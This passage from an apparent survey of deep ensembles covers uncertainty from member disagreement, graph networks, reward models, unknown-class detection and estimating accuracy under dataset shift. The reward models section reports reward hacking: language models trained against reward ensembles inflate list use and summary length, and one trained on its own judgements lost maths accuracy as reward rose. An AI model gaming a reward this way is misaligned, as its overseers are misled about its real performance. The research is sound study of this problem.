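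$$I(Y; \text{network}) = I(Y; \text{group}) + I(Y; \text{network} \mid \text{group}).$$

The left side is the disagreement among all the networks, which does not depend on how they are grouped. Larger groups move disagreement from the first term on the right to the second, which cannot be measured from the group averages alone.

Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them collapsed on SVHN images, which belong to classes absent from the training data, and became slightly worse at separating these images from CIFAR-10 images. Part of the collapse comes from having fewer groups to compare. If $V$ is the variance of one network's predictions across seeds, the expected variance among $S$ groups of $M$ networks is $(1 - 1/S)\,V/M$. From the smallest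 groups to the largest, this falls by a factor of 23, with a factor of 12 due to averaging within groups and about 1.9 due to having fewer groups.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units. Results from ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST fit this idea. As the networks became wider, their mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, mutual information became slightly better at distinguishing digits from clothing. Lower disagreement is therefore not always less informative, but a threshold chosen for small networks could be far too high for large ones.

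Other explanations are possible. In the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues, width alone reduces the variance between members, and theory predicts that infinitely wide networks trained under certain conditions all learn the same function. To look for a hidden ensemble, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by learning which weights each should keep. The smaller networks disagreed with one another almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. But the procedure rewarded them for keeping different weights, which may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch considers the result consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

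### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks make predictions about linked data, such as road networks or molecules. In message passing, the usual design, each layer updates a node using information from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared single networks with ensembles of five. The last column shows how much more probability (or probability density, for regression) the ensemble gave to the true answer than a single network did, calculated from the difference in NLL.

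| | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Gain in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (classification) | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0% |
| Tolokers2 (classification) | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV (classification) | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews (regression) | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| QM9 (regression) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |
| Chameleon (regression) | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% |

Vieira and colleagues contrast these gains with gains of about 20% in computer vision. MolHIV could not reach 20%, because even perfect predictions would raise the likelihood by only 12%, but the gains on CiteSeer and Tolokers2 are small even without that comparison.

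In regression, the gain came mainly from better point predictions. On Artnetviews and QM9, combining the ensemble's mean with the variance from one randomly chosen member gave nearly the same NLL as the full ensemble. Calibration got worse on QM9 and Chameleon.

To create a structural shift, the researchers trained on nodes whose neighbours had few links to one another and tested on nodes whose neighbours had many. On Artnetviews, the ensemble's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.60 on the original split to 0.36 on the shifted one. The benefit of averaging did not grow with the errors, and the ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network was still below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2.

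The proposed explanation is that message passing makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. All members fit the labels at the training nodes, so they agree there. If their predictions also change little from one node to the next, they cannot move far apart at nodes close to the training nodes. To make this precise, let a member's energy be the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between its predictions at the two ends. If the members fit the training labels exactly and their mean energy is at most $E$, the variance of their predictions, summed over all nodes, is at most

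$$\frac{E - E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is smaller when unlabelled nodes are less well connected to labelled ones. With one unlabelled node between two labelled ones, $\lambda = 2$. With a chain of nine unlabelled nodes between them, $\lambda \approx 0.098$, so the same spare energy allows about 20 times as much total variance.

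This fits the larger gain on Chameleon, where linked nodes often have different values, so a good model can't be as smooth. But the bound covers only predictions for individual nodes, so it does not explain why members also agreed on MolHIV and QM9, where each prediction is for a whole molecule.

The members' weights differed. Averaging them into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that the members computed nearly the same function in different ways.

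### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers and usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, or generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either method shifts the data, because it favours answers unlike those in the reward model's training set. It also favours answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, and when a language model earns high scores by exploiting such mistakes, this is called reward hacking. Ensembles are still the main way to measure reward models' uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

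Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on in-distribution data but disagreed about the answers that optimisation favoured, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its starting point.

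They then compared a single reward model with ensembles of five on a summarisation task, using each to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% with the single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles' choices higher.

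Even different pretraining seeds did not prevent reward hacking. When an ensemble supplied the reward in training, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All the members rewarded these changes. In the preference data, people had chosen slightly longer summaries on average, so every reward model could learn the same shortcut, that longer was better, and apply it to lengths it had never seen.

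Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that pretraining has a lasting influence. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love", even when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical. An ensemble whose members were all built on one of these families would probably share that family's bias.

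Mixing model families does not fully solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of models from four families, including the model itself. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the average reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 if the members are equally accurate, and even an unlimited number of such members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The members may be less correlated than this, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model appears as an error shared by all the members. In a test on mathematics problems with known answers, using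 five reward models instead of one to choose from 32 attempts raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

### Which shared origins matter

Starting from the same pretrained weights limits an ensemble's gains but does not always eliminate them. The WILDS image ensembles became more accurate although their members shared a pretrained network, and the transformers that Şuteu and Şerban tested on ImageNet-C stayed well calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues used different foundation models and also got well-calibrated ensembles on natural shifts, but the variety of models may not be the reason, because good pretraining may also improve each member's calibration.

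Sharing frozen features is more restrictive, and the satellite-image ensembles in *Beyond Accuracy* remained badly calibrated under heavy cloud. But replacing the small classifier on top of the frozen model with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, so the frozen features were not the only cause.

A misleading feature in the training data, such as the scanner marking, is harder to deal with because changing the seed or even the foundation model does not remove it. The hospital would need scans in which the marking does not predict the diagnosis, either for ordinary training or for the methods that reward disagreement on unlabelled images.

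## Disagreement on a single input as a warning

Ensemble members can all make the same error on an input, so agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct. Disagreement might still be a useful warning. All members fit the same training labels, so they should agree on inputs close to the training data. Further away, the data constrain them less, so different random seeds can lead to different answers. A hospital might therefore take disagreement on a scan as a sign that it came from a new scanner or shows an unknown disease.

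Disagreement among the members lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction, so that confidence already partly reflects it. Measuring disagreement separately is worthwhile only if it adds information to that confidence, or to the uncertainty in each member's own prediction.

### Comparing inputs with equal member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$, the expected Brier score that Rahaman and Thiery used in their proof. An ensemble's uncertainty is then its members' mean uncertainty plus their disagreement, measured by the variance of their predictions. If disagreement is a separate sign of shift, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar images with the same mean uncertainty among members.

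Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but nearly the same on shifted and in-distribution images that had the same mean member uncertainty. In their main examples, which used CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2 as shifted data, the difference was about 1%.

An invented example shows how both results can be true.

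| Members' mean uncertainty | Share of familiar scans | Disagreement, familiar | Share of new scans | Disagreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.03 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 10% | 0.15 | 40% | 0.15 |
| All scans | 100% | 0.042 | 100% | 0.078 |

Mean disagreement nearly doubles on the new scans, but only because more of them fall in the row where members are uncertain. If half of all incoming scans are from the new scanner, a scan with a mean member uncertainty of 0.30 has an 80% chance of being new. Knowing that its disagreement is 0.15 doesn't change that chance, because familiar scans in the same row have the same disagreement.

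There were exceptions among the artificially corrupted images. For example, one network design had clearly higher disagreement under the heaviest Gaussian noise, even when member uncertainty was equal. These exceptions followed no consistent pattern across networks or corruptions. The result also may not extend to every task. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, disagreement rose under the future climate while the members' mean entropy fell slightly at long range, so disagreement added information there.

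Abe and colleagues contrast their result with exact Bayesian inference in a Gaussian process. They fitted the process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the axis, and looked at its predictions between −5 and 0, where it had no data. At the same noise level, the posterior variance was much higher there than between 0 and 5. They conclude that one should not interpret ensemble members as true posterior samples.

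The Gaussian process uses a fixed formula for the noise, so its noise estimate cannot change in response to a lack of data. A neural network's own uncertainty, however, can rise on unfamiliar images, and comparing only images on which the members are equally uncertain removes that part of the warning. The test therefore shows that disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty on these image datasets, but not that the ensembles failed to react to the shift.

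### Detecting unknown classes

Disagreement might be more useful for inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using five 50-layer residual networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They used nine sets of unknown images, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, medical images, random noise, and ImageNet classes similar to the 200 known ones. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one.

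| Score | Mean of nine sets | iNaturalist | Similar ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0% | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| Single network, Energy | 88.6% | 90.8% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 88.2% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Ensemble, mean member entropy | 88.1% | 91.7% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, mean Energy | 90.2% | 92.4% | 77.6% |

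Mutual information, the score based only on disagreement, did worse on average than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, mutual information had a false positive rate of 90% at a true positive rate of 95%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy.

The reason is that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. With 200 classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at most $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. If the members' mean entropy is 4.5, their mutual information cannot exceed 0.8. Members tended to be unsure about unknown images, so their mean entropy was high and left little room for disagreement. (The paper's text says that mean entropy was lower on these images, but its argument and results require it to be higher.)

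One exception supports this explanation. Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, a collection of unknown images chosen because a trained network was confident about them. Disagreement may therefore be most useful when members are confidently wrong in different ways.

Xia and Bouganis explain the ensemble's advantage over a single network differently. Deciding whether an image is known or unknown is itself a two-class classification task, and members make different mistakes at it. One member may score an unknown plant as familiar when the other four score it as unfamiliar. Averaging their scores reduces such mistakes, just as averaging probabilities reduces mistakes about the label.

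They therefore recommend choosing a good detection score for a single network and averaging it over the members. Their example is Energy, which uses the logits $v_k$ directly:

$$\text{Energy} = -\log \sum_k e^{v_k}.$$

Logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, and therefore the same entropy. Their Energy scores are −10.1 and −2.1, and the higher score marks the second input as less familiar. The choice of score mattered more than ensembling in this test, since Energy from one network had a higher mean AUC than any of the ensemble scores based on probabilities. But entropy had a higher AUC on the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones, which are probably more like a new disease on an otherwise ordinary X-ray.

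*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* derives a further limitation of small ensembles. When a small ensemble is very confident overall, its mutual information has to be smaller than its mean member entropy, whatever the true source of the uncertainty. Suppose the averaged prediction of five members gives the second of two classes a probability of 0.01. The members disagree most if one gives that class 0.05 and the others give it zero. Even then, the mutual information is only 0.016, while the mean member entropy is 0.040. With 100 members, one could be certain of the second class and the rest certain of the first, which would raise the mutual information to 0.056 and reduce the mean entropy to zero.

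This may partly explain why measured disagreement falls as networks grow more confident. In the paper's experiments, networks with 4 to 41 million weights had to detect inputs from three classes left out of their training data. For the largest networks, mutual information made up only about 20% of total entropy, and mean member entropy was often the better detector. Adding members raised mutual information's share and improved detection with both scores.

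### Training members to disagree on new classes

Disagreement detects unknown classes much better if the members are trained to disagree on images from those classes. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, do this with an unlabelled batch that mixes known and unknown classes, such as all the X-rays a hospital took in one week.

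The method starts from a network trained on the known classes and makes several copies. Each copy gets its own arbitrary label, which applies to every image in the batch. The label might be "pneumonia" for one copy and "healthy" for another. Each copy then trains on its version of the batch together with the original, correctly labelled data.

If a healthy scan in the batch is labelled "pneumonia", the label conflicts with the many healthy scans in the original data, so the copy learns it slowly. The original data has nothing that conflicts with the arbitrary label for scans of a new disease, so the copy learns that label quickly. With the right amount of training, the copies agree on known diseases and disagree on the new one. If they train for too long, they also memorise the arbitrary labels for known diseases and disagree on nearly everything.

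Țifrea and colleagues use accuracy on a separate validation set of known classes to decide when to stop training. This accuracy starts to fall when a copy begins giving its arbitrary label to known images, so they keep the version with the highest validation accuracy. They prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size and each cluster has few wrong labels. Real images may not meet these conditions.

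The method was tested on three datasets, with half the classes in each treated as unknown. It used three members, while the ordinary ensemble used five. The table gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 81% |

They also compared two ways of scoring an image: the entropy of the members' average prediction, and the mean distance between pairs of members' predictions. Across six tasks, the distance score did slightly worse than entropy for ordinary ensembles (86% against 87%) but much better for five-member ensembles trained to disagree (94% against 77%). Different random seeds alone had not produced enough of the kind of disagreement that the distance score relies on.

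On a benchmark of medical images, the method raised the mean AUC from 85% for the best earlier method to 91%. But on one collection of chest X-rays with held-out diseases, its AUC was 46%, which is no better than guessing.

The method can also detect shifted images of known classes. Its mean AUC on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 96%, compared with 68% for an ordinary ensemble, although its members had trained on the same images without labels. Țifrea and colleagues point out that users may not want to flag all such images, because the classifier may still label many of them correctly.

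A hospital could not use this method to check a scan as soon as it arrives. It would first have to collect a batch with at least a few cases of the new disease and then retrain the ensemble members, so the first patients with the disease would go unflagged until the next weekly run.

### What the spread across seeds measures

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement cannot directly show how much the predictions would change with a different training sample. Even so, people often take disagreement to mean that the model has seen too little data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* separates the variation between members trained on the same data from the variation caused by changing the training sample.

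The method creates several versions of the training set by giving the examples random weights, which imitates drawing new samples from the same population. It then trains a group of networks with different seeds on each version. As in Kirsch's ensembles of ensembles, the total mutual information is the sum of the disagreement within groups, which is the seed component because only the seed varies there, and the disagreement between groups, which is the resampling component. The paper proves that the total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows, provided that the model can represent the true probabilities and the data determine its parameters uniquely, but it describes these assumptions as doubtful for neural networks.

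The table gives the size of the resampling component, and of an ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information, relative to the seed component.

| Task | Resampling component | Ordinary deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

An ordinary ensemble therefore measures the seed component fairly well but misses the rest. It appears to capture roughly 54% to 78% of the total, based on dividing the last column by one plus the resampling component. The share is lowest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images.

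The paper suggests that practitioners may reduce uncertainty more by adding ensemble members than by collecting data. The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't vary the amount of data, and more data could reduce both components. Adding members makes the average less dependent on the seeds but provides no new evidence about the right answer.

These tests did not include dataset shift, and neither component is designed to measure it. Reweighting the training set does not remove a misleading feature such as the scanner marking, so both components could be close to zero on a scan where the marking misleads every network.

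### Abstaining, flagging and labelling

Gillis and Trappenberg list three standard uses for splitting uncertainty into its parts: deciding when to abstain, detecting unknown data and choosing which examples to label. The case for measuring disagreement separately differs among these uses.

The ensemble's averaged confidence is a better guide than disagreement for deciding when to abstain. If every member gives each of two diagnoses a probability of 0.5, the members agree, but the prediction will be wrong about half the time and a radiologist should see the scan. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that the averaged top-class probability works better than mutual information, a measure of disagreement, for choosing which predictions to withhold.

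The same paper finds mutual information more informative for detecting unknown data, whereas Xia and Bouganis did not. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar advantage on hospital records. When a five-member ensemble trained on intensive-care patients was used to detect newborns as unfamiliar data, the AUC was 75.2% with mutual information and 70.1% with top-class probability. The comparison covered only one trained ensemble and did not include mean member entropy or Energy, so it does not show that disagreement was the best available score.

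The newborn test also shows that a rise in average disagreement is weak evidence about individual patients. The variance of the members' predictions was 2.7 times as high on newborns as on familiar patients, while mutual information was 2.3 times as high, yet variance had a slightly lower AUC, at 75.0%. A hospital that wants to flag unfamiliar scans should compare several scores on examples of conditions left out of training. For images, mean Energy is a reasonable first choice, but the results on similar ImageNet classes are a reason to try entropy too.

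The theoretical case for using disagreement is strongest when choosing which scans to label. A label is more likely to improve the model when members make confident but conflicting predictions, because it shows which was closer to the truth, than when all members are uncertain. Kirsch notes that this use requires training on new data to approximate Bayesian updating. Ranking scans by disagreement can still miss useful ones, because members trained on the same sample may agree on a prediction that would have been different had they been trained on another sample.

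## Disagreement across unlabelled data as an estimate of accuracy

A hospital with a new scanner also needs to know how accurate its classifier is on the new images as a whole. Measuring this directly requires a radiologist to label some of the images, but the hospital can use unlabelled images to count how often two networks disagree.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this count can come close to the error rate. Two networks with an error rate of $e$ each could disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if their mistakes are identical, to a fraction $2e$ of them, if they never err on the same input. In practice the disagreement rate was usually near $e$. The table gives averages for 18-layer residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

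| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. The first two rows are more useful for deep ensembles, because the networks in those rows can share all their training data, as ensemble members do.

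### Why disagreement can equal error

Imagine training a network from every possible random seed, and let $v_k(x)$ be the share of these networks that give input $x$ the label $k$. Two randomly chosen networks both choose label $k$ with probability $v_k(x)^2$, and one network is right with probability $v_Y(x)$, where $Y$ is the true label. Averaged over the inputs,

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Bigr], \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[v_Y(x)].$$

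Now suppose the vote shares are calibrated, so that among inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks choose class $k$, a share $q$ really belong to class $k$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[v_Y(x)] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_k(x)\,\mathbf{1}[Y=k]\bigr] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_k(x)^2\bigr],$$

and the two rates are equal. For example, suppose 80% of the networks diagnose pneumonia on each scan in some group, the rest call it healthy, and 80% of the patients have pneumonia. Two networks disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$. A single network is wrong on 20% of the pneumonia scans and 80% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$.

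This kind of calibration concerns the members' votes rather than their averaged probabilities, and it covers every class, unlike ECE. Jiang and colleagues prove that the condition need only hold on average over the classes, and that error and disagreement differ by at most the corresponding calibration error. For the networks that differed only in their initial weights, this limit was 0.098 and the actual difference was 0.030.

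### Why the equality fails under shift

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof that makes the weakness easier to see. The expected disagreement is the error rate one would predict if the true labels followed the vote shares, so it equals the actual error only if that prediction is right on average. They call the method circular because checking calibration on the new scans requires labels, and a hospital with labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

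Kirsch and Gal found that calibration does not stay the same, so assuming that it does would not avoid the problem. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Three measures of calibration error rose as images with more disagreement were included, and all three were worse on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which suggests that disagreement could be useful after a correction, although the theory does not explain this trend.

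Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under shift on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, it held approximately in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

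In the worst case, every network relies on the scanner marking and gives the same wrong diagnosis for every scan. Disagreement is then zero and the error rate is 100%. A partial failure is more likely and harder to notice. Suppose the marking leads all the networks to the same wrong diagnosis on 20% of the new scans, while on the remaining scans error and disagreement are both 10%. Overall disagreement is then 8%, but the error rate is 28%.

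### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do not assume that agreement equals accuracy. They start from the accuracy trend across models, which is often a line on the scale $\Phi^{-1}$, known as the probit scale. Fitting that line normally takes labelled shifted data. But they found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line, which one can fit without those labels:

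$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{in}}) + b.$$

Suppose that networks which agree on 90% of familiar scans agree on 79% of the new ones, and that networks which agree on 97% of familiar scans agree on 93% of the new ones. The line through these points has a slope of about 1.1 and an intercept of about −0.6. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar scans, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, so

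$$1.1 \times 1.645 - 0.6 \approx 1.21, \qquad \Phi(1.21) \approx 0.89.$$

The estimated accuracy on the new scans is 89%. If this network and another had agreed on 93% of the scans, using their agreement rate as the accuracy estimate would have given 93%.

Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For two networks, it estimates the average of their shifted accuracies on the probit scale as

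$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{shifted}}) + a\left(\text{average of } \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{in}})\right).$$

If two networks with 95% accuracy agreed on 97% of familiar scans but only 91% of new ones, this formula would give 86% instead of 89%. Three or more networks provide enough pairs to solve for each network's accuracy separately.

The table compares ALine-D with raw agreement and with a method by Garg and colleagues that needs only one network. That method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions on familiar data that fall below it equals the error rate on that data. It then uses the share of predictions on new data that fall below the threshold as the estimated error rate. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points.

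| Shifted data | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Raw agreement | $R^2$ of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 0.993 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 0.424 |

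On the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear linear trend. A user can see the poor fit for agreement without labels and know not to trust the accuracy estimate.

A good fit of the agreement line is less informative, because the accuracy estimates can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, the agreement line fits almost perfectly, yet the estimates are off by 3.9 points on average. The agreement line has a slope of 0.84 and the accuracy line a slope of 0.77, a statistically significant difference that can't be detected without labels.

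Most of these tests used more than 150 networks per dataset, far more than a hospital would train. Baek and colleagues also tried copies of one network saved during a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The method appears to work only for neural networks. For random forests and several other kinds of model, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line.

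### Fine-tuned foundation models

Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model may agree too much for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by varying one source of randomness at a time. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so its figures cannot be compared with the percentage points above.

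| What varies in fine-tuning | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the output layer | 14.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random output layers reliably gave matching lines for agreement and accuracy. With the other two sources of randomness, agreement still followed a strong linear trend, but it fell too little under shift, so its line lay too close to the diagonal. This problem is more serious than the poor fit on tissue slides, because a team that checked only $R^2$ would have accepted a much too optimistic estimate of accuracy.

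Combining several pretrained language models, including versions of GPT, OPT and Llama, also worked well on text. For questions about Amazon reviews, the average error was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for the confidence threshold. On ImageNetV2 the threshold did better, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons exclude shifts on which the agreement line had an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

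### A bound from a classifier trained to disagree

Random seeds may not produce the disagreement that would reveal an error, so some methods train for it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use it to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement rate on new data minus their disagreement rate on familiar data:

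$$\Delta(h, h') = \mathrm{dis}_{\text{new}}(h, h') - \mathrm{dis}_{\text{familiar}}(h, h').$$

If $h'$ always gave the true label, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in the error rate of $h$. The true labels are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one the true labels would give. With $n$ familiar examples and $m$ new ones, the error on new data is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

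$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \hat\Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n + 4m)\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the discrepancy measured on these examples.

Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of 1,000 familiar scans, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of those scans and 20% of 500 new ones, a difference of 17 points. At $\delta = 0.01$ the last term is 12 points, so the limit on the network's error rate on the new scans is $5 + 17 + 12 = 34\%$. With ten times as many scans of each kind, the last term would be under 4 points.

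The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the network's internal features or its logits. The critic could reveal that the network relies on the scanner marking if the features also describe the lungs. If the features contain only the marking, the critic has nothing else to use, so the limit may be too low.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. These results are for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which make features from familiar and new data hard to tell apart.

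| Method | Mean absolute error | Share of cases with true error within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using logits, without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% |

The confidence threshold gave the closest estimates on average but overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. With domain-adversarial training, the limit from logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this failure because such training suppresses the differences that a critic needs. They did not compare their method with agreement-on-the-line.

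### Detecting harmful shift from a small batch

A hospital may want a warning after a few dozen scans, when any estimate of accuracy would be too imprecise. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for this situation. It trains new classifiers to fit the labelled training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new scans. Disagreement should be harder to achieve on scans that resemble the training data, because that data largely determines their labels.

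The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the training data plus a term that rewards disagreement with the deployed model on the batch. For a batch of $m$ inputs, this term has a weight of $1/(m+1)$ per input. Together, the disagreements therefore count for less than one training example, which discourages disagreement that would reduce accuracy on familiar data. Up to five classifiers are trained in turn, each to disagree only on inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees with the deployed model.

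To set the threshold, the method repeats this procedure on 100 batches of unseen familiar data. It raises an alarm if the new batch has more disagreement than 95% of them, so about 5% of familiar batches cause a false alarm. A variant compares the entropy of the averaged predictions instead. The table shows how often each method detected a shift at this false-alarm rate.

| | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
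|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The benefit is clearest on the tissue slides. With ten slides, classifiers trained to disagree detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary ensemble disagreement. The heart-disease comparison is less direct because Detectron used decision trees and the ensemble used small neural networks.

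Testing many small batches also increases the chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, five batches of ten from CIFAR-10.1 would trigger at least one alarm about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a single batch of 50, but five familiar batches would trigger at least one false alarm 23% of the time.

Model accuracy fell on all three of these shifts. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to familiar data, so the results do not show how often Detectron would flag data from a new scanner on which the classifier still works well. The test also requires the training data, and new classifiers must be trained for every batch. If they are trained for too long, they learn to disagree on everything, including familiar data.

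### Monitoring without the training data

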